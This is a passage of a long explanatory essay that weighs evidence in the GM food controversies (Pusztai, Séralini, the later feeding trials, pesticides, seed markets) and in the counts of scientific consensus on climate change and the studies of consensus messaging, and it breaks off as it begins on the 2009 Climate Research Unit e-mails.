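Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, studied potatoes with a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that deters insects. On 10 August 1998 he said on the British television programme *World in Action* that rats fed GM potatoes had grown less and had weaker immune systems. Two days later the institute suspended him. He told the British Parliament's Science and Technology Committee (1999) that it had also confiscated his data and threatened legal action if he discussed the work. The institute's press release had described the wrong potatoes, made with a jackbean lectin, and each side blamed the other for the mix-up.

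The Rowett Research Institute (1998) audited Pusztai's data in a day, and two of the four auditors were its own scientists. The auditors counted 12 feeding experiments, the first seven of which used no GM potatoes. They found no effect of the snowdrop lectin on growth and judged the immune results too variable to interpret. Pusztai disagreed, pointing to differences in organ weights and immune response after 10 days. He accepted that the immune difference was absent after 110 days, but suggested that toxins in the potatoes had suppressed the response in all the rats.

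The Royal Society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999), based on reports from six anonymous reviewers, found the rat experiments too flawed to support any conclusion. The GM potatoes contained almost 20 percent less protein than the ordinary ones, so the researchers gave some rats extra protein, and either the shortage or the supplement could have caused the differences between groups of rats. The people taking the measurements apparently knew which rats had eaten what. The society added that harm from GM food could not be "categorically ruled out". The British government's Committee on Toxicity's *Statement on studies of potatoes genetically modified to produce Galanthus nivalis lectin* raised similar objections and noted that nobody had applied to sell the potatoes.

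That October *The Lancet* published Ewen and Pusztai's *Effect of diets containing genetically modified potatoes expressing Galanthus nivalis lectin* (1999), which examined groups of six rats after 10 days on each diet. According to *Science, safety, and trust*, a later review of the controversy, the stomach lining was thicker in rats that ate the lectin, whether in GM potatoes or added to ordinary ones, but only the GM potatoes made the lining of the jejunum, part of the small intestine, grow. Ewen and Pusztai suggested that the method of inserting the gene was responsible, a more alarming explanation than the lectin itself because it might apply to other GM crops.

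Testing that idea requires a potato that has gone through the same insertion process without receiving the lectin gene. The Rowett's auditors noted that the researchers had prepared the genetic material for such a potato but never used one as a control. Radford (1999), in *Doubt cast on methods used in attempt to show effect on humans*, quotes the *Lancet*'s editor, Richard Horton, as saying that publication was "not a vindication of Pusztai's earlier claims".

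Pusztai's data did not support what he said on television, and the institute's harsh treatment of him does not change that. He had a stronger case when he told MPs that he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper on the nutritional effects of GM food. The Royal Society also wanted regulators to consider long-term feeding studies.

### Séralini's rats

In September 2012 Gilles-Eric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen, published a two-year rat study of NK603, a Monsanto maize that tolerates Roundup. The paper included photographs of rats with very large tumours. *A Closer Look at GE Corn Findings* (Nicole, 2012) reports that journalists who wanted an early copy had to agree not to consult outside experts before publication, so the first news stories appeared without independent comment.

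Séralini, Clair and colleagues (2014), in *Republished study*, describe 200 rats, divided into ten groups of ten for each sex. Three groups ate GM maize at 11, 22 or 33 percent of their diet, three ate the same amounts of GM maize that farmers had sprayed with Roundup, and three drank water containing Roundup. The last group was the control. Five of the ten control females had mammary tumours, compared with these numbers in the treated groups:

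| Treatment | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM maize | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| GM maize sprayed with Roundup | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Roundup in drinking water | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Every treated group of females did worse than the control, but dose made little difference. The strongest Roundup solution was about 45 million times as concentrated as the weakest, yet nine rats in each group had tumours. Séralini and colleagues replied that chemicals that disrupt hormones need not do more harm at higher doses. That is possible, but chance would produce the same pattern. The results for males were less consistent. The Conversation's *Genetically modified corn and cancer* points out that males on 22 and 33 percent GM maize had fewer cancers than the control males.

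The rats were Sprague-Dawleys, a strain prone to tumours. According to Scientific American's *Hyped Genetically Modified Maize Study Faces Growing Scrutiny*, the breeder's figures show that only a third of males and fewer than half of females live for two years. EFSA's *Review of the Séralini et al. (2012) publication* (2012) concluded that the tumour findings were probably due to chance. It also objected that the only control group ate a diet containing 33 percent maize, so the rats on 11 and 22 percent GM maize had no proper comparison.

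Small groups of animals can produce high tumour rates by chance. Suppose half of all rats of some strain get tumours whatever they eat. In a group of ten, seven or more will have tumours about 17 percent of the time. In a study with nine such groups, the chance that at least one has a tumour rate of 70 percent or more is therefore 82 percent. With 50 rats in each group, that chance is about 3 percent.

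Of Séralini's 100 female rats, 77 had mammary tumours. If diet made no difference, a control group of ten would include five or fewer affected rats, as his did, about 6 percent of the time. But his team examined 34 organs and 56 other measures in both sexes, so some unusual results were to be expected by chance. All nine treated groups also shared one control group, so if that group happened to have unusually few tumours, all nine would look dangerous.

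Séralini and colleagues defended the design by saying they had set out to study long-term toxicity, not cancer, and had used the same strain and analysed the same number of rats as Monsanto's 90-day study. The comparison is a fair criticism of Monsanto's study, because groups of ten can easily miss real harm. It does not support the tumour finding from their longer study, since few rats of any strain get tumours within 90 days.

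In November 2013 the journal retracted the paper. In *Elsevier Announces Article Retraction from Journal Food and Chemical Toxicology* (2013), the editor said he had found no fraud, and that the results, "while not incorrect", were inconclusive. An open letter published by Times Higher Education objected that publishing ethics allow retraction only for misconduct, honest error, plagiarism or unethical research. ENSSER (2013), a European network of scientists critical of GM crops, called the retraction a "travesty of science". Séralini's team blamed another editor, who had once worked for Monsanto. That editor told Scientific American that he had played no part in the decision.

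The objection about the rules is reasonable, since journals leave many inconclusive papers in print. Another journal, *Environmental Sciences Europe*, republished the study in 2014, with an editor's note that republication implied no judgement of its content. *Transcriptome and metabolome analysis of liver and kidneys of rats* (Mesnage, Arno and colleagues, 2017), which Séralini co-wrote, examined gene activity in organs from the same animals. Its results did not distinguish the rats fed GM maize from the controls.

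### The publicly funded trials

Three publicly funded European projects then ran better studies. One of them, GRACE, tested MON810, a Bt maize, in five 90-day rat trials and a one-year trial. The 90-day trials had 10 to 20 rats of each sex per group, according to *Variability of control data and relevance of observed group differences*. The researchers found no harm from the maize. *Expression profiling of key pathways in rat liver* reports changes in some stress-response genes in males from the one-year trial, but nothing consistent across the sexes that the researchers could attribute to the GM maize.

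The G-TwYST project tested Séralini's claim directly. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) reports no adverse effects in rats fed NK603 that had or had not been sprayed with Roundup, for up to two years. Each two-year group had 50 rats of each sex, from a strain with fewer natural tumours. The staff who cared for the rats and did the autopsies did not know which diet each rat had eaten. The pathologist who read the tissue slides did know, which is standard practice but leaves some room for bias. The team answered 158 written comments from outsiders and offered its raw data to anyone who wanted it. The French project GMO90+ fed rats NK603 or MON810 for six months and in 2019 also reported no biologically meaningful effects.

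Even a study with 50 rats per group can miss a real effect. If a food raised the tumour rate from 50 to 70 percent, a comparison of two such groups would detect the difference only about half the time. But Séralini had reported large tumours in 30 percent of control females and 50 to 80 percent of treated ones. Groups of 50 would detect a difference between 30 percent and 65 percent, the midpoint of that range, about 95 percent of the time.

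Critics of GM food were right that its early safety record depended heavily on industry. *Strategic science translation in emerging science* cites a review that found companies had funded or conducted most of the feeding studies on glyphosate-tolerant soya, often using beans that had not been sprayed with glyphosate. The later trials answer much of that criticism, at least for the two types of maize they tested.

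### Butterflies, weeds, insects and stray genes

In May 1999 the Cornell entomologist John Losey and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 44 percent of monarch butterfly caterpillars died within four days on milkweed leaves dusted with Bt maize pollen. None died on leaves with ordinary maize pollen or no pollen. The monarch became a symbol of the campaign against GM crops.

The experiment showed that the pollen could kill caterpillars but did not measure how much of it they encountered in the wild. In 2001 university and government scientists published field measurements in *PNAS* showing that pollen from the common varieties of Bt maize was usually too sparse on milkweed to do noticeable harm. One variety, Event 176, was much more toxic, but it covered less than 2 percent of American maize land and companies were already withdrawing it. A 2004 follow-up study by Galen Dively and colleagues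 found that long exposure to pollen from the common varieties reduced survival to adulthood by about 24 percent. Few caterpillars had that exposure, so the researchers estimated the extra deaths across the breeding population at 0.6 percent.

Herbicide-tolerant crops may have done monarchs more damage than Bt pollen. The glyphosate sprayed on them kills milkweed, the only plant monarch caterpillars eat. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated in 2013 that milkweed in the American Midwest fell by 58 percent between 1999 and 2010, and monarch production there by 81 percent. Other researchers blame the weather and deaths during migration, and a 2019 study of museum specimens suggests that the decline began decades before GM crops. Campaigners were probably right to worry about monarchs, although Bt pollen was not the cause of the decline.

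Industry made the worse forecast about weeds. In 1997 Monsanto scientists argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to glyphosate, because making a resistant crop had required complicated genetic work. Resistant horseweed appeared in Delaware soya fields within about three years, and resistant Palmer amaranth, which can ruin a cotton crop, followed in Georgia. More than 50 weed species worldwide now have resistant populations. Weeds evolve resistance to any herbicide that farmers overuse, and some of these species became resistant in orchards or non-GM fields, but GM crops encouraged farmers to rely on glyphosate alone.

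Companies responded with crops that tolerate older herbicides as well. One of these herbicides, dicamba, drifts onto neighbouring farms, and a University of Missouri scientist estimated that it damaged 3.6 million acres of American soya in 2017. In 2020 and 2024, courts struck down its approval for use on growing crops, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved it again in February 2026.

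Regulators planned better for resistant insects. In the United States they required farmers to plant some non-Bt crops nearby as a refuge. A rare resistant moth then usually mates with one of the many susceptible moths from the refuge, and a crop that makes enough of the toxin kills their offspring. Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues reported in 2023 that 11 pest species had evolved resistance serious enough to weaken a Bt crop in the field. They counted 26 such cases by 2020, up from 3 in 2005, and found no loss of susceptibility in 30 other cases. The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, shows how much management matters. Indian farmers rarely planted refuges, and the insect now survives both Bt toxins in their cotton. American farmers planted refuges and later released sterile moths, and in 2018 the government declared the insect eradicated from the country's cotton.

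Genes from GM crops also spread. In Oregon, pollen from a field trial of herbicide-tolerant grass fertilised plants up to 21 kilometres away, and the grass still grows wild there. In 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported GM genes in traditional maize in Oaxaca, Mexico. *Nature* later said the evidence had not justified publishing their paper. A large survey in 2003 and 2004 found no GM genes, but another team detected some in 2009. Critics were right that farmers could not fully contain the crops. There is much less evidence that the stray genes have damaged wild plants, though they have cost farmers export sales.

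### Yields and pesticides

The most cited evidence for the benefits of GM crops is a 2014 meta-analysis by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim of the University of Göttingen. They statistically combined the results of 147 earlier studies and found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22 percent, cut pesticide use by 37 percent and raised farmers' profits by 68 percent.

These averages combine two traits with very different results. Insect-resistant crops raised yields by about 25 percent and reduced pesticide quantities by about 42 percent. Herbicide-tolerant crops raised yields by only about 9 percent and did not reduce pesticide use. Gains were also larger in developing countries, where farmers had fewer other ways to control insects. Better farmers often adopt new seed first, so some studies may attribute to the seed gains that came from the farmer's skill. The data also predate widespread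 pink bollworm resistance in India.

American farm records show a similar split. Edward Perry and colleagues found in 2016 that growers of herbicide-tolerant soya used 28 percent more herbicide by weight than other soya growers. When they weighted each herbicide by its estimated harm to people and wildlife, the two groups' use was about the same. Growers of insect-resistant maize used about 11 percent less insecticide. Advocates who said GM crops would reduce chemical use were right about insecticides, but herbicide-tolerant soya brought no reduction on either measure.

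### The National Academies and the dissenters

A 20-member committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined more than 900 papers for *Genetically Engineered Crops*, published in May 2016. It found no substantiated evidence that GM foods on the market were less safe than conventional ones. The committee noted that many of the animal studies were badly designed or too small, but that together they gave reasonable evidence of safety. It also compared North Americans, who had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with western Europeans, who had eaten very little. Rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease and autism had not diverged in ways that pointed to GM food. Although this comparison would reveal a large effect, it could easily miss a small one.

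The committee's findings on yields and weeds were less encouraging for the industry. It found no sign that GM crops had changed how fast American yields of maize, soya and cotton were rising, and it called herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. Its finding on yields is compatible with Klümper and Qaim's. They compared farms with and without GM seed, often in places with severe insect damage, while the committee looked at national trends in a country that already controlled its pests. If GM traits added 5 percent to American yields over 15 years of adoption, annual yield growth would rise by only about a third of a percentage point, which would be hard to detect because weather can change a single harvest by far more.

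In October 2013 the European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility (ENSSER) issued the best-known dissent, a statement that there was no scientific consensus on the safety of GM crops. About 300 researchers eventually signed it. They objected that nobody had run health studies on people who ate GM food, that study results conflicted, and that official bodies had endorsed case-by-case testing, not GM crops in general. They did not claim to have shown that GM food was harmful.

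ENSSER's statement partly agrees with the committee, which also warned against sweeping statements about GM crops and found no long-term studies of people who eat GM food. The two disagree about how much the missing studies matter. ENSSER's signatories treat the gaps as a reason to withhold judgement, but every conventional food has the same gaps, and crops bred with radiation or chemicals that cause mutations face far fewer tests. Since 2013, G-TwYST and GMO90+ have added the kind of long-term evidence that the signatories wanted. Surveys of scientists measure agreement more directly than a petition does.

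### Glyphosate: hazard and risk

Glyphosate use worldwide has grown almost fifteenfold since herbicide-tolerant crops arrived in 1996, so its safety has become part of the GM dispute. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". This is a finding of hazard, meaning that the evidence suggests glyphosate can cause cancer at some dose. Risk is the chance that it will do so at the doses people receive. IARC puts processed meat in the same top category as tobacco because there is strong evidence that both cause cancer, yet tobacco causes about a million cancer deaths a year and processed meat about 34,000.

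A WHO panel on pesticide residues concluded in 2016 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through food. Both WHO bodies could be right, because IARC assessed whether glyphosate can cause cancer and the panel assessed the risk from food. But this distinction does not explain the whole disagreement, because EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency also assessed the hazard and did not find enough evidence to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. IARC relied on public research and gave weight to studies of commercial mixtures such as Roundup. Regulators also used unpublished company studies, mostly of pure glyphosate, which is one reason Monsanto's influence on the research matters.

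The human evidence on the weedkiller glyphosate comes mostly from farm workers. A 2018 study of 54,000 American pesticide users found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at issue. A 2019 meta-analysis estimated a 41 percent higher risk among the most exposed people. About 2 percent of Americans develop the disease at some point, so an increase of that size would raise the figure to 2.8 percent for heavily exposed workers. It doesn't imply a comparable increase for people who eat the crops. In 2025 Italy's Ramazzini Institute reported extra tumours in rats at doses that European regulators consider safe. It used Sprague-Dawley rats, as Séralini did, but its larger groups, with about 50 rats of each sex, make the result harder to dismiss than his.

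### Seeds and companies

The claim about corporate power has held up better than the claim about food. After a wave of mergers that ended in 2018, four companies sold more than half of the world's commercial seed. The US Department of Agriculture found that seed prices for crops grown mainly from GM varieties rose an average of 463 percent between 1990 and 2020, while the prices farmers received for their crops rose 56 percent. Part of the increase was for traits that saved farmers money on labour and insecticide. GM technology is not the only cause, since companies also patent conventional plants, and the high cost of getting a GM crop approved keeps small firms out.

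Some warnings about the companies were wrong. Campaigners said that expensive Bt cotton seed had caused a wave of suicides among Indian farmers. Guillaume Gruère and Debdatta Sengupta, of the International Food Policy Research Institute, found in 2011 that the number of farmer suicides had stayed roughly level after the cotton arrived in 2002. The technology also doesn't have to belong to a large company. Farmers in Bangladesh grow a publicly distributed Bt aubergine and can save the seed.

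### Gene-edited crops

Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. An American company began selling oil from gene-edited soya in 2019, and a Japanese one put a tomato on sale in 2021. EFSA concluded in 2020 that small edits of this kind posed no new hazards compared with conventional breeding, but the French food safety agency, ANSES, recommended assessing the plants case by case, because an edit can change a plant's composition in unexpected ways. There are still few feeding studies of gene-edited crops, and the trials of NK603 and MON810, which were modified differently, are only indirect evidence about them.

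The three claims in the older dispute over GM crops apply unevenly to gene-edited crops. A small edit that could have arisen naturally gives little reason to fear the food, but a crop edited to tolerate herbicide would put the same pressure on weeds to evolve resistance as a GM one, and companies can patent both kinds. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to exempt many edited plants from most GM rules, but not plants edited to tolerate herbicides or make insecticides.

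## Counts of expert agreement, and tests of telling the public about them

In 2013, the year ENSSER's signatories denied that scientists agreed about GM crops, a group of volunteers published the best-known count of scientific agreement on climate change. *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) found that 97 percent of papers that took a position on the cause of global warming endorsed the view that humans were responsible. John Cook ran Skeptical Science, and Dana Nuccitelli was the dana1981 who scored the contrarian forecasts, so both had already taken a side.

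### How Cook's team reached 97 percent

The team searched the Web of Science, a database of academic journals, for articles from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and found 12,465. After they removed papers that were not peer-reviewed, were unrelated to climate or lacked an abstract, 11,944 remained.

Twenty-four volunteers then rated the abstracts without seeing the author, journal or date. Two of them independently placed each abstract on a seven-point scale, from a statement that humans cause most of the warming (level 1) to a statement that they cause less than half (level 7). The two raters disagreed about 33 percent of the abstracts at first and 16 percent after comparing notes. A third person settled the remaining disagreements.

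| Final rating | Abstracts | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cause most of the warming | 64 | 0.5% |
| Humans cause warming, no amount given | 922 | 7.7% |
| Implies that humans cause warming | 2,910 | 24.4% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% |
| Cause uncertain | 40 | 0.3% |
| Rejects or minimises the human role | 78 | 0.7% |

The first three rows add up to 3,896 endorsements. The famous percentage leaves out the abstracts that took no position:

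3,896 / (3,896 + 40 + 78) = 97.1 percent

There is a good reason to leave out the two thirds of abstracts that took no position. Biologists rarely mention that they accept evolution, and a researcher measuring the effect of warm water on fish has no need to say why the water is warming. Cook's team tested this explanation by emailing 8,547 authors and asking them to rate their own papers based on the full text. The authors rated 2,142 papers and put only 35.5 percent in the "no position" group. Among the rest, 97.2 percent endorsed the human cause. However, only 14 percent replied, and people who liked the project may have been more willing to help.

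### Tol's objections and the reply

Richard Tol, the economist whose survey of climate damage Ridley had cited, published the most detailed criticism, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (Tol, 2014). He pointed out that a search for "climate change" without the word "global" finds about four times as many papers. He concluded that Cook's sample was unrepresentative but could not say in which direction this biased the result.

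He also suspected that the volunteers got tired. Twelve of them had rated an average of 1,922 abstracts each, and the average rating drifted as they worked. Tol asked for data on who had rated what and when, but Cook refused. In their *Reply*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) said that releasing more data would compromise the raters' anonymity. They also showed that the drift came almost entirely from changes in the share of "no position" abstracts, which hardly affects the 97 percent.

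Tol's most quoted number was 91 percent. He estimated that 6.7 percent of the final ratings were still wrong and corrected for them by assuming that errors in every category followed the same pattern. But there were 7,930 "no position" abstracts and only 78 rejections, so moving even a few percent of the larger group into the smaller one multiplies the rejections. Tol's correction moved 293 abstracts from "no position" to rejection. When the volunteers had reviewed disputed "no position" abstracts, only 1.8 percent of the disputes ended with the abstract rated as a rejection. Cook's team was right to use the pattern the volunteers had recorded, which gave 97 percent again.

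Tol's stronger objection was that most of the papers were not about the cause of warming. An economist designing a carbon tax relies on other people's research for the cause of warming, so counting her paper as an endorsement adds little evidence. Tol found agreement of 92.8 percent among papers on methods, which include measurement and basic climate science, and 94.4 percent among papers on past climates. After also correcting for misrated papers, he got about 90 percent.

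Even that is a large majority, and Tol wrote that he had "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct". Two years later he wrote in *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016) that better documentation of the rating process would establish Cook's paper as "our best estimate of the consensus".

### Other ways of counting

The historian Naomi Oreskes had published a smaller count in 2004. She read 928 abstracts and judged that 75 percent endorsed human-caused warming and none rejected it. Cook's team rated almost the same set of papers and found that only 28 percent endorsed it and, again, none rejected it. Oreskes had assumed that papers on the effects of warming, or on ways to reduce it, accepted the human cause, while Cook's volunteers required some sign of this in the abstract.

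In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman of the University of Illinois at Chicago reported a survey that 3,146 Earth scientists answered. When asked whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures, 82 percent said yes. Among climate specialists who published mostly on climate change, 75 of 77 (97 percent) said yes. The specialists are the better judges, but 77 people is a small group.

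In 2010, William Anderegg, Stephen Schneider and colleagues classified 1,372 researchers by the public statements they had signed and ranked them by how many climate papers they had published. Between 97 and 98 percent of the most published researchers accepted the IPCC's main conclusions. Critics replied that hostile journals might keep dissenters from publishing. That could lower dissenters' rankings, but it cannot explain why surveys of specialists give about the same result.

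*Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) updated Cook's count with papers published from 2012 to 2020. Its lead author, Mark Lynas, is a former anti-GM campaigner. The researchers found 88,125 papers, rated a random sample of 3,000 and removed 282 that were not about climate. They rated four of the remaining 2,718 as sceptical and so put the consensus at 1 − 4/2,718, or 99.85 percent.

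Lynas and colleagues count the 69 percent of abstracts that took no position as agreement. They argue that scientists who doubted the human cause would be unlikely to publish so many studies of its effects without mentioning their doubts. That is plausible, but it infers a lot from what abstracts leave out. The choice matters little here, because they got 99.53 percent using Cook's method, which excludes those abstracts.

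### What the 97 percent agree on

Most of the endorsements in these counts say or imply that humans are warming the climate, without saying how much. None of the counts measured agreement on how harmful the warming will be or what governments should do. Lukewarmers such as Michaels and Ridley could therefore agree with most of the 97 percent.

The rating scale sometimes mixed views on what caused the warming with views on how harmful it would be. Lynas and colleagues' example of an explicit rejection is an abstract saying that the temperature record "provides little support for the catastrophic view of the greenhouse effect". A scientist could write that and still think humans had caused all the warming.

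People who want action on climate often claim more than the counts support. In *Measure the climate consensus yourself with our Interactive Rating System*, Cook (2013) proudly mentioned that President Obama had tweeted about his paper. The tweet said 97 percent of scientists agreed that climate change was "real, man-made and dangerous", but the paper's volunteers had not rated danger. Ramanujan's (2021) university press release, *More than 99.9% of studies agree*, gave a higher figure than Lynas and colleagues' main estimate and described their work as a survey of all 88,125 papers.

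Opponents have misused the same data. A comment reposted by Ikon London Magazine claims that the true consensus is 0.3 percent. The critic David Legates and colleagues had accepted only 41 of the 64 abstracts in Cook's top category, and 41 is 0.3 percent of all 11,944 abstracts. By the same method, only 9 abstracts, or 0.08 percent, support the view that humans cause less than half of the warming. Among just the abstracts that gave an amount, the split is 41 to 9, or 82 percent for a mainly human cause, and the share rises to 88 percent if all 64 are counted.

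There is less evidence about how serious a problem climate scientists think climate change is. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed scientists who helped write the IPCC's latest report, and 88 percent of the 92 who replied called climate change a crisis.

### GM food and nuclear power

In 2014 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put the same questions to 2,002 American adults and 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society. It published the results in January 2015:

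| Statement | Scientists | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM foods are generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% | 51 |
| Climate change is mostly due to human activity | 87% | 50% | 37 |
| Favour building more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% | 20 |

Scientists agreed as strongly about the safety of GM food as about climate change, but the public disagreed with them more on GM food. Anyone who calls climate sceptics deniers for rejecting the view of most scientists therefore needs a separate argument for doubting that GM food is safe. Likewise, anyone who cites scientists to defend GM crops needs a separate argument for dismissing them on climate.

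The 88 percent for GM food is better compared with the 87 percent for climate in the same survey than with the 97 percent, because AAAS members come from every field and many know little about plant genetics. Doran and Zimmerman showed that agreement on climate is higher among specialists. The same may be true of GM food, but Pew's overall figure does not separate specialists from other scientists.

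Counting papers works less well for GM food. José Domingo and Jordi Giné Bordonaba, two toxicologists in Spain, reviewed the safety studies in 2011 and found that roughly as many research groups raised serious concerns about GM crops as reported that they were safe. ENSSER's side could cite that as evidence of a lack of consensus. But such a count gives a study with ten rats per group as much weight as one with fifty.

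Pew's question on nuclear power was about policy, not fact. A scientist could accept every official estimate of the deaths from Chernobyl and still oppose new reactors because they are expensive. A 65 percent majority of scientists is also well short of a consensus, so someone who disagrees with it is not denying the science. The public has since moved closer to the scientists' position, with 59 percent of American adults favouring more nuclear plants in Pew's 2025 survey, up from 43 percent in 2020.

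### The gateway belief model

Pew found in 2016 that only 27 percent of American adults thought almost all climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. In Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, Cook argued that this matters because people who think scientists disagree will think they "might as well wait until the scientists work it out".

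Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist now at Cambridge, and his colleagues turned this idea into the gateway belief model in 2015. In their model, a message about the 97 percent first raises people's estimate of scientific agreement. That makes them more likely to believe that climate change is real and human-caused, and to worry about it. Belief and worry then increase their support for action. The researchers tested the model on 1,104 Americans, and the messages raised the average estimate by about 13 percentage points.

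Psychologists usually report such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. With an effect of 0.5, the average person who saw the message scores higher than about 69 percent of those who did not. With an effect of 0.1, that share is about 54 percent, and with no effect it is 50 percent.

Effects shrink at each step of the model. Suppose the message raises perceived agreement by 0.5, each unit of perceived agreement raises belief by 0.2, and each unit of belief raises support for policy by 0.4. Belief then rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and support by 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04. An experiment would need about 10,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.04 reliably.

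Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, reanalysed the 2015 data and called the gateway an illusion. He found that people who had read the message were hardly more supportive of climate action than those who had not. Van der Linden's team had inferred the later steps largely from correlations, and perceived agreement could correlate with belief because people who already believe in global warming assume that scientists do too. The team replied that it had designed the study to test the chain of steps, and in 2019 it reported the same pattern among 6,301 Americans.

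Kahan also objects that laboratory experiments poorly reproduce the conditions of political debate. Participants read one clear message and answer questions a few minutes later. Outside the laboratory, people also hear opponents attack the figure, and according to Kahan's theory of cultural cognition, they tend to judge evidence in the way that suits their group. He has pointed out that campaigners were publicising the consensus long before 2013. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* featured Oreskes's count in 2006, yet Americans remained divided.

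The experiments' design may also exaggerate the effects. Many researchers ask people to estimate what share of scientists agree, show them the true figure and then ask again, which makes the desired answer obvious. In one experiment that left out the first question, the messages had no significant overall effect on climate attitudes.

Some people also resent being told what to think, a response psychologists call reactance. Rode (2022) noted that an earlier experiment found reactance to a consensus message reduced support for climate policy. That experiment did not show the message's total effect, which could still be positive if it persuaded other people.

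### Results across many experiments

Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, combined 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination. Two years later, Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, published a new experiment with 10,527 people. It compared people who read about the 97 percent with a control group who did not. The two results agree closely:

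| Effect of the message on | 43 earlier experiments | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief in the scientific claim | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | not reported | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | not reported | 0.02 |

People readily learn the figure, but it changes their own beliefs only a little. Većkalov and colleagues found no direct effect on support for public action (95 percent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.08). That interval includes the 0.04 from the worked example, so the result is compatible with a gateway effect too small to matter much in any single campaign. They did not measure the successive steps of the model. An earlier meta-analysis by Rode and others, which covered many kinds of climate message, also found no effect on support.

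Their experiment is also evidence against the worry that such messages backfire. People on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mostly because they started with lower ones. Adding to the message that 88 percent of IPCC authors call climate change a crisis did not further increase worry or support for action.

The researchers recruited largely through social media, and 68 percent of the participants had a degree. Before reading anything, participants put scientific agreement at 85 percent on average, which left little room for the message to raise their estimates. A more typical sample might have shown larger effects on belief. Vote Earth Now's *Saying "97% of scientists believe climate change is real and caused by humans" increases action and reduces polarisation* credits the message with an effect on action that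 the experiment did not find.

Telling people that experts disagree seems to have about as large an effect as telling them that experts agree. A separate meta-analysis of research on communicating uncertainty found that messages about disagreement reduced favourable attitudes by 0.12. Luntz's advice to stress the lack of scientific certainty therefore had some basis, though a single message of either kind changes few minds.

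### GM food and the newer trials

Consensus messages work about as well for GM food as for climate change, according to a meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg, a communication scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and his colleagues. His earlier experiments included only Americans with mistaken beliefs about one of the two subjects. Some of them also read an explanation of what a scientific consensus is and how it comes about. Medical Xpress' *Explaining scientific consensus may help to convince naysayers* (2021) reports that people with false beliefs about GM food were more likely to change them after learning of the consensus, and that the explanation may strengthen the effect. The approach worked less well for climate change, according to Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change*. One possible reason is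 that Americans' views on climate change split along party lines far more than their views on GM food, so those who still reject that humans are causing climate change have more invested in their view.

A message about expert agreement on GM food needs an accurate figure, and no count like Cook's exists to supply one. Communicators can cite the 88 percent from the Pew survey, but it reflects the opinion of scientists in general, which readers might reasonably give less weight than agreement among specialists.

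*Expert Consensus Messaging as a Lever Against Vaccination Misinformation* (Kause and Schmid, 2025) tested whether consensus messages protect people against misinformation. Kause and Schmid told some of 1,020 Germans how strongly experts supported a vaccine against an invented disease, then showed them false claims about it. In the full sample, the message did not make the false claims less convincing or increase people's intention to get the vaccine. The expected effects appeared only among participants who correctly answered a question checking whether they had taken in the message. Kause and Schmid had not planned that analysis, and people who pay attention may differ from the rest in other ways.

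Researchers have tested consensus messages on nuclear power much less. In an American online experiment published in 2026, about 1,600 people learned what share of scientists, Democrats or Republicans favoured expanding it, and they revised their estimates by about 7 points on average across all versions. The figure for scientists was Pew's 65 percent. Someone who had guessed 80 percent would have learned that fewer scientists favoured expansion than they thought, so an honest message about nuclear power can lower a person's estimate of agreement as well as raise it.

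## What internal documents from climate scientists, Exxon and Monsanto showed

Counts of papers and surveys of opinion record what people are willing to say in public. Charges of alarmism or denial often allege that the accused privately know better. The best evidence for that is what they wrote when they did not expect outsiders to read it. The charge of bad faith is strong if their private statements conflicted with their public ones. If the statements matched, the accused may have been wrong, secretive or rude, but they were not lying.

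### The e-mails from the Climatic Research Unit

In November 2009 somebody copied more than 1,000 e-mails and about 3,000 other documents from a back-up server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit. The unit had about 16 staff, but it produced one of the main records of global land temperature. An anonymous poster on a sceptical blog called the files a "random selection". The university commissioned *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010), which presumed that someone had picked the files to support a viewpoint, since they made up less than 0.3 percent of those on the server. The story broke 17 days before the United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen, and critics named it Climategate. Police concluded in 2012 that an outsider had broken in over the internet, but they never identified anyone.

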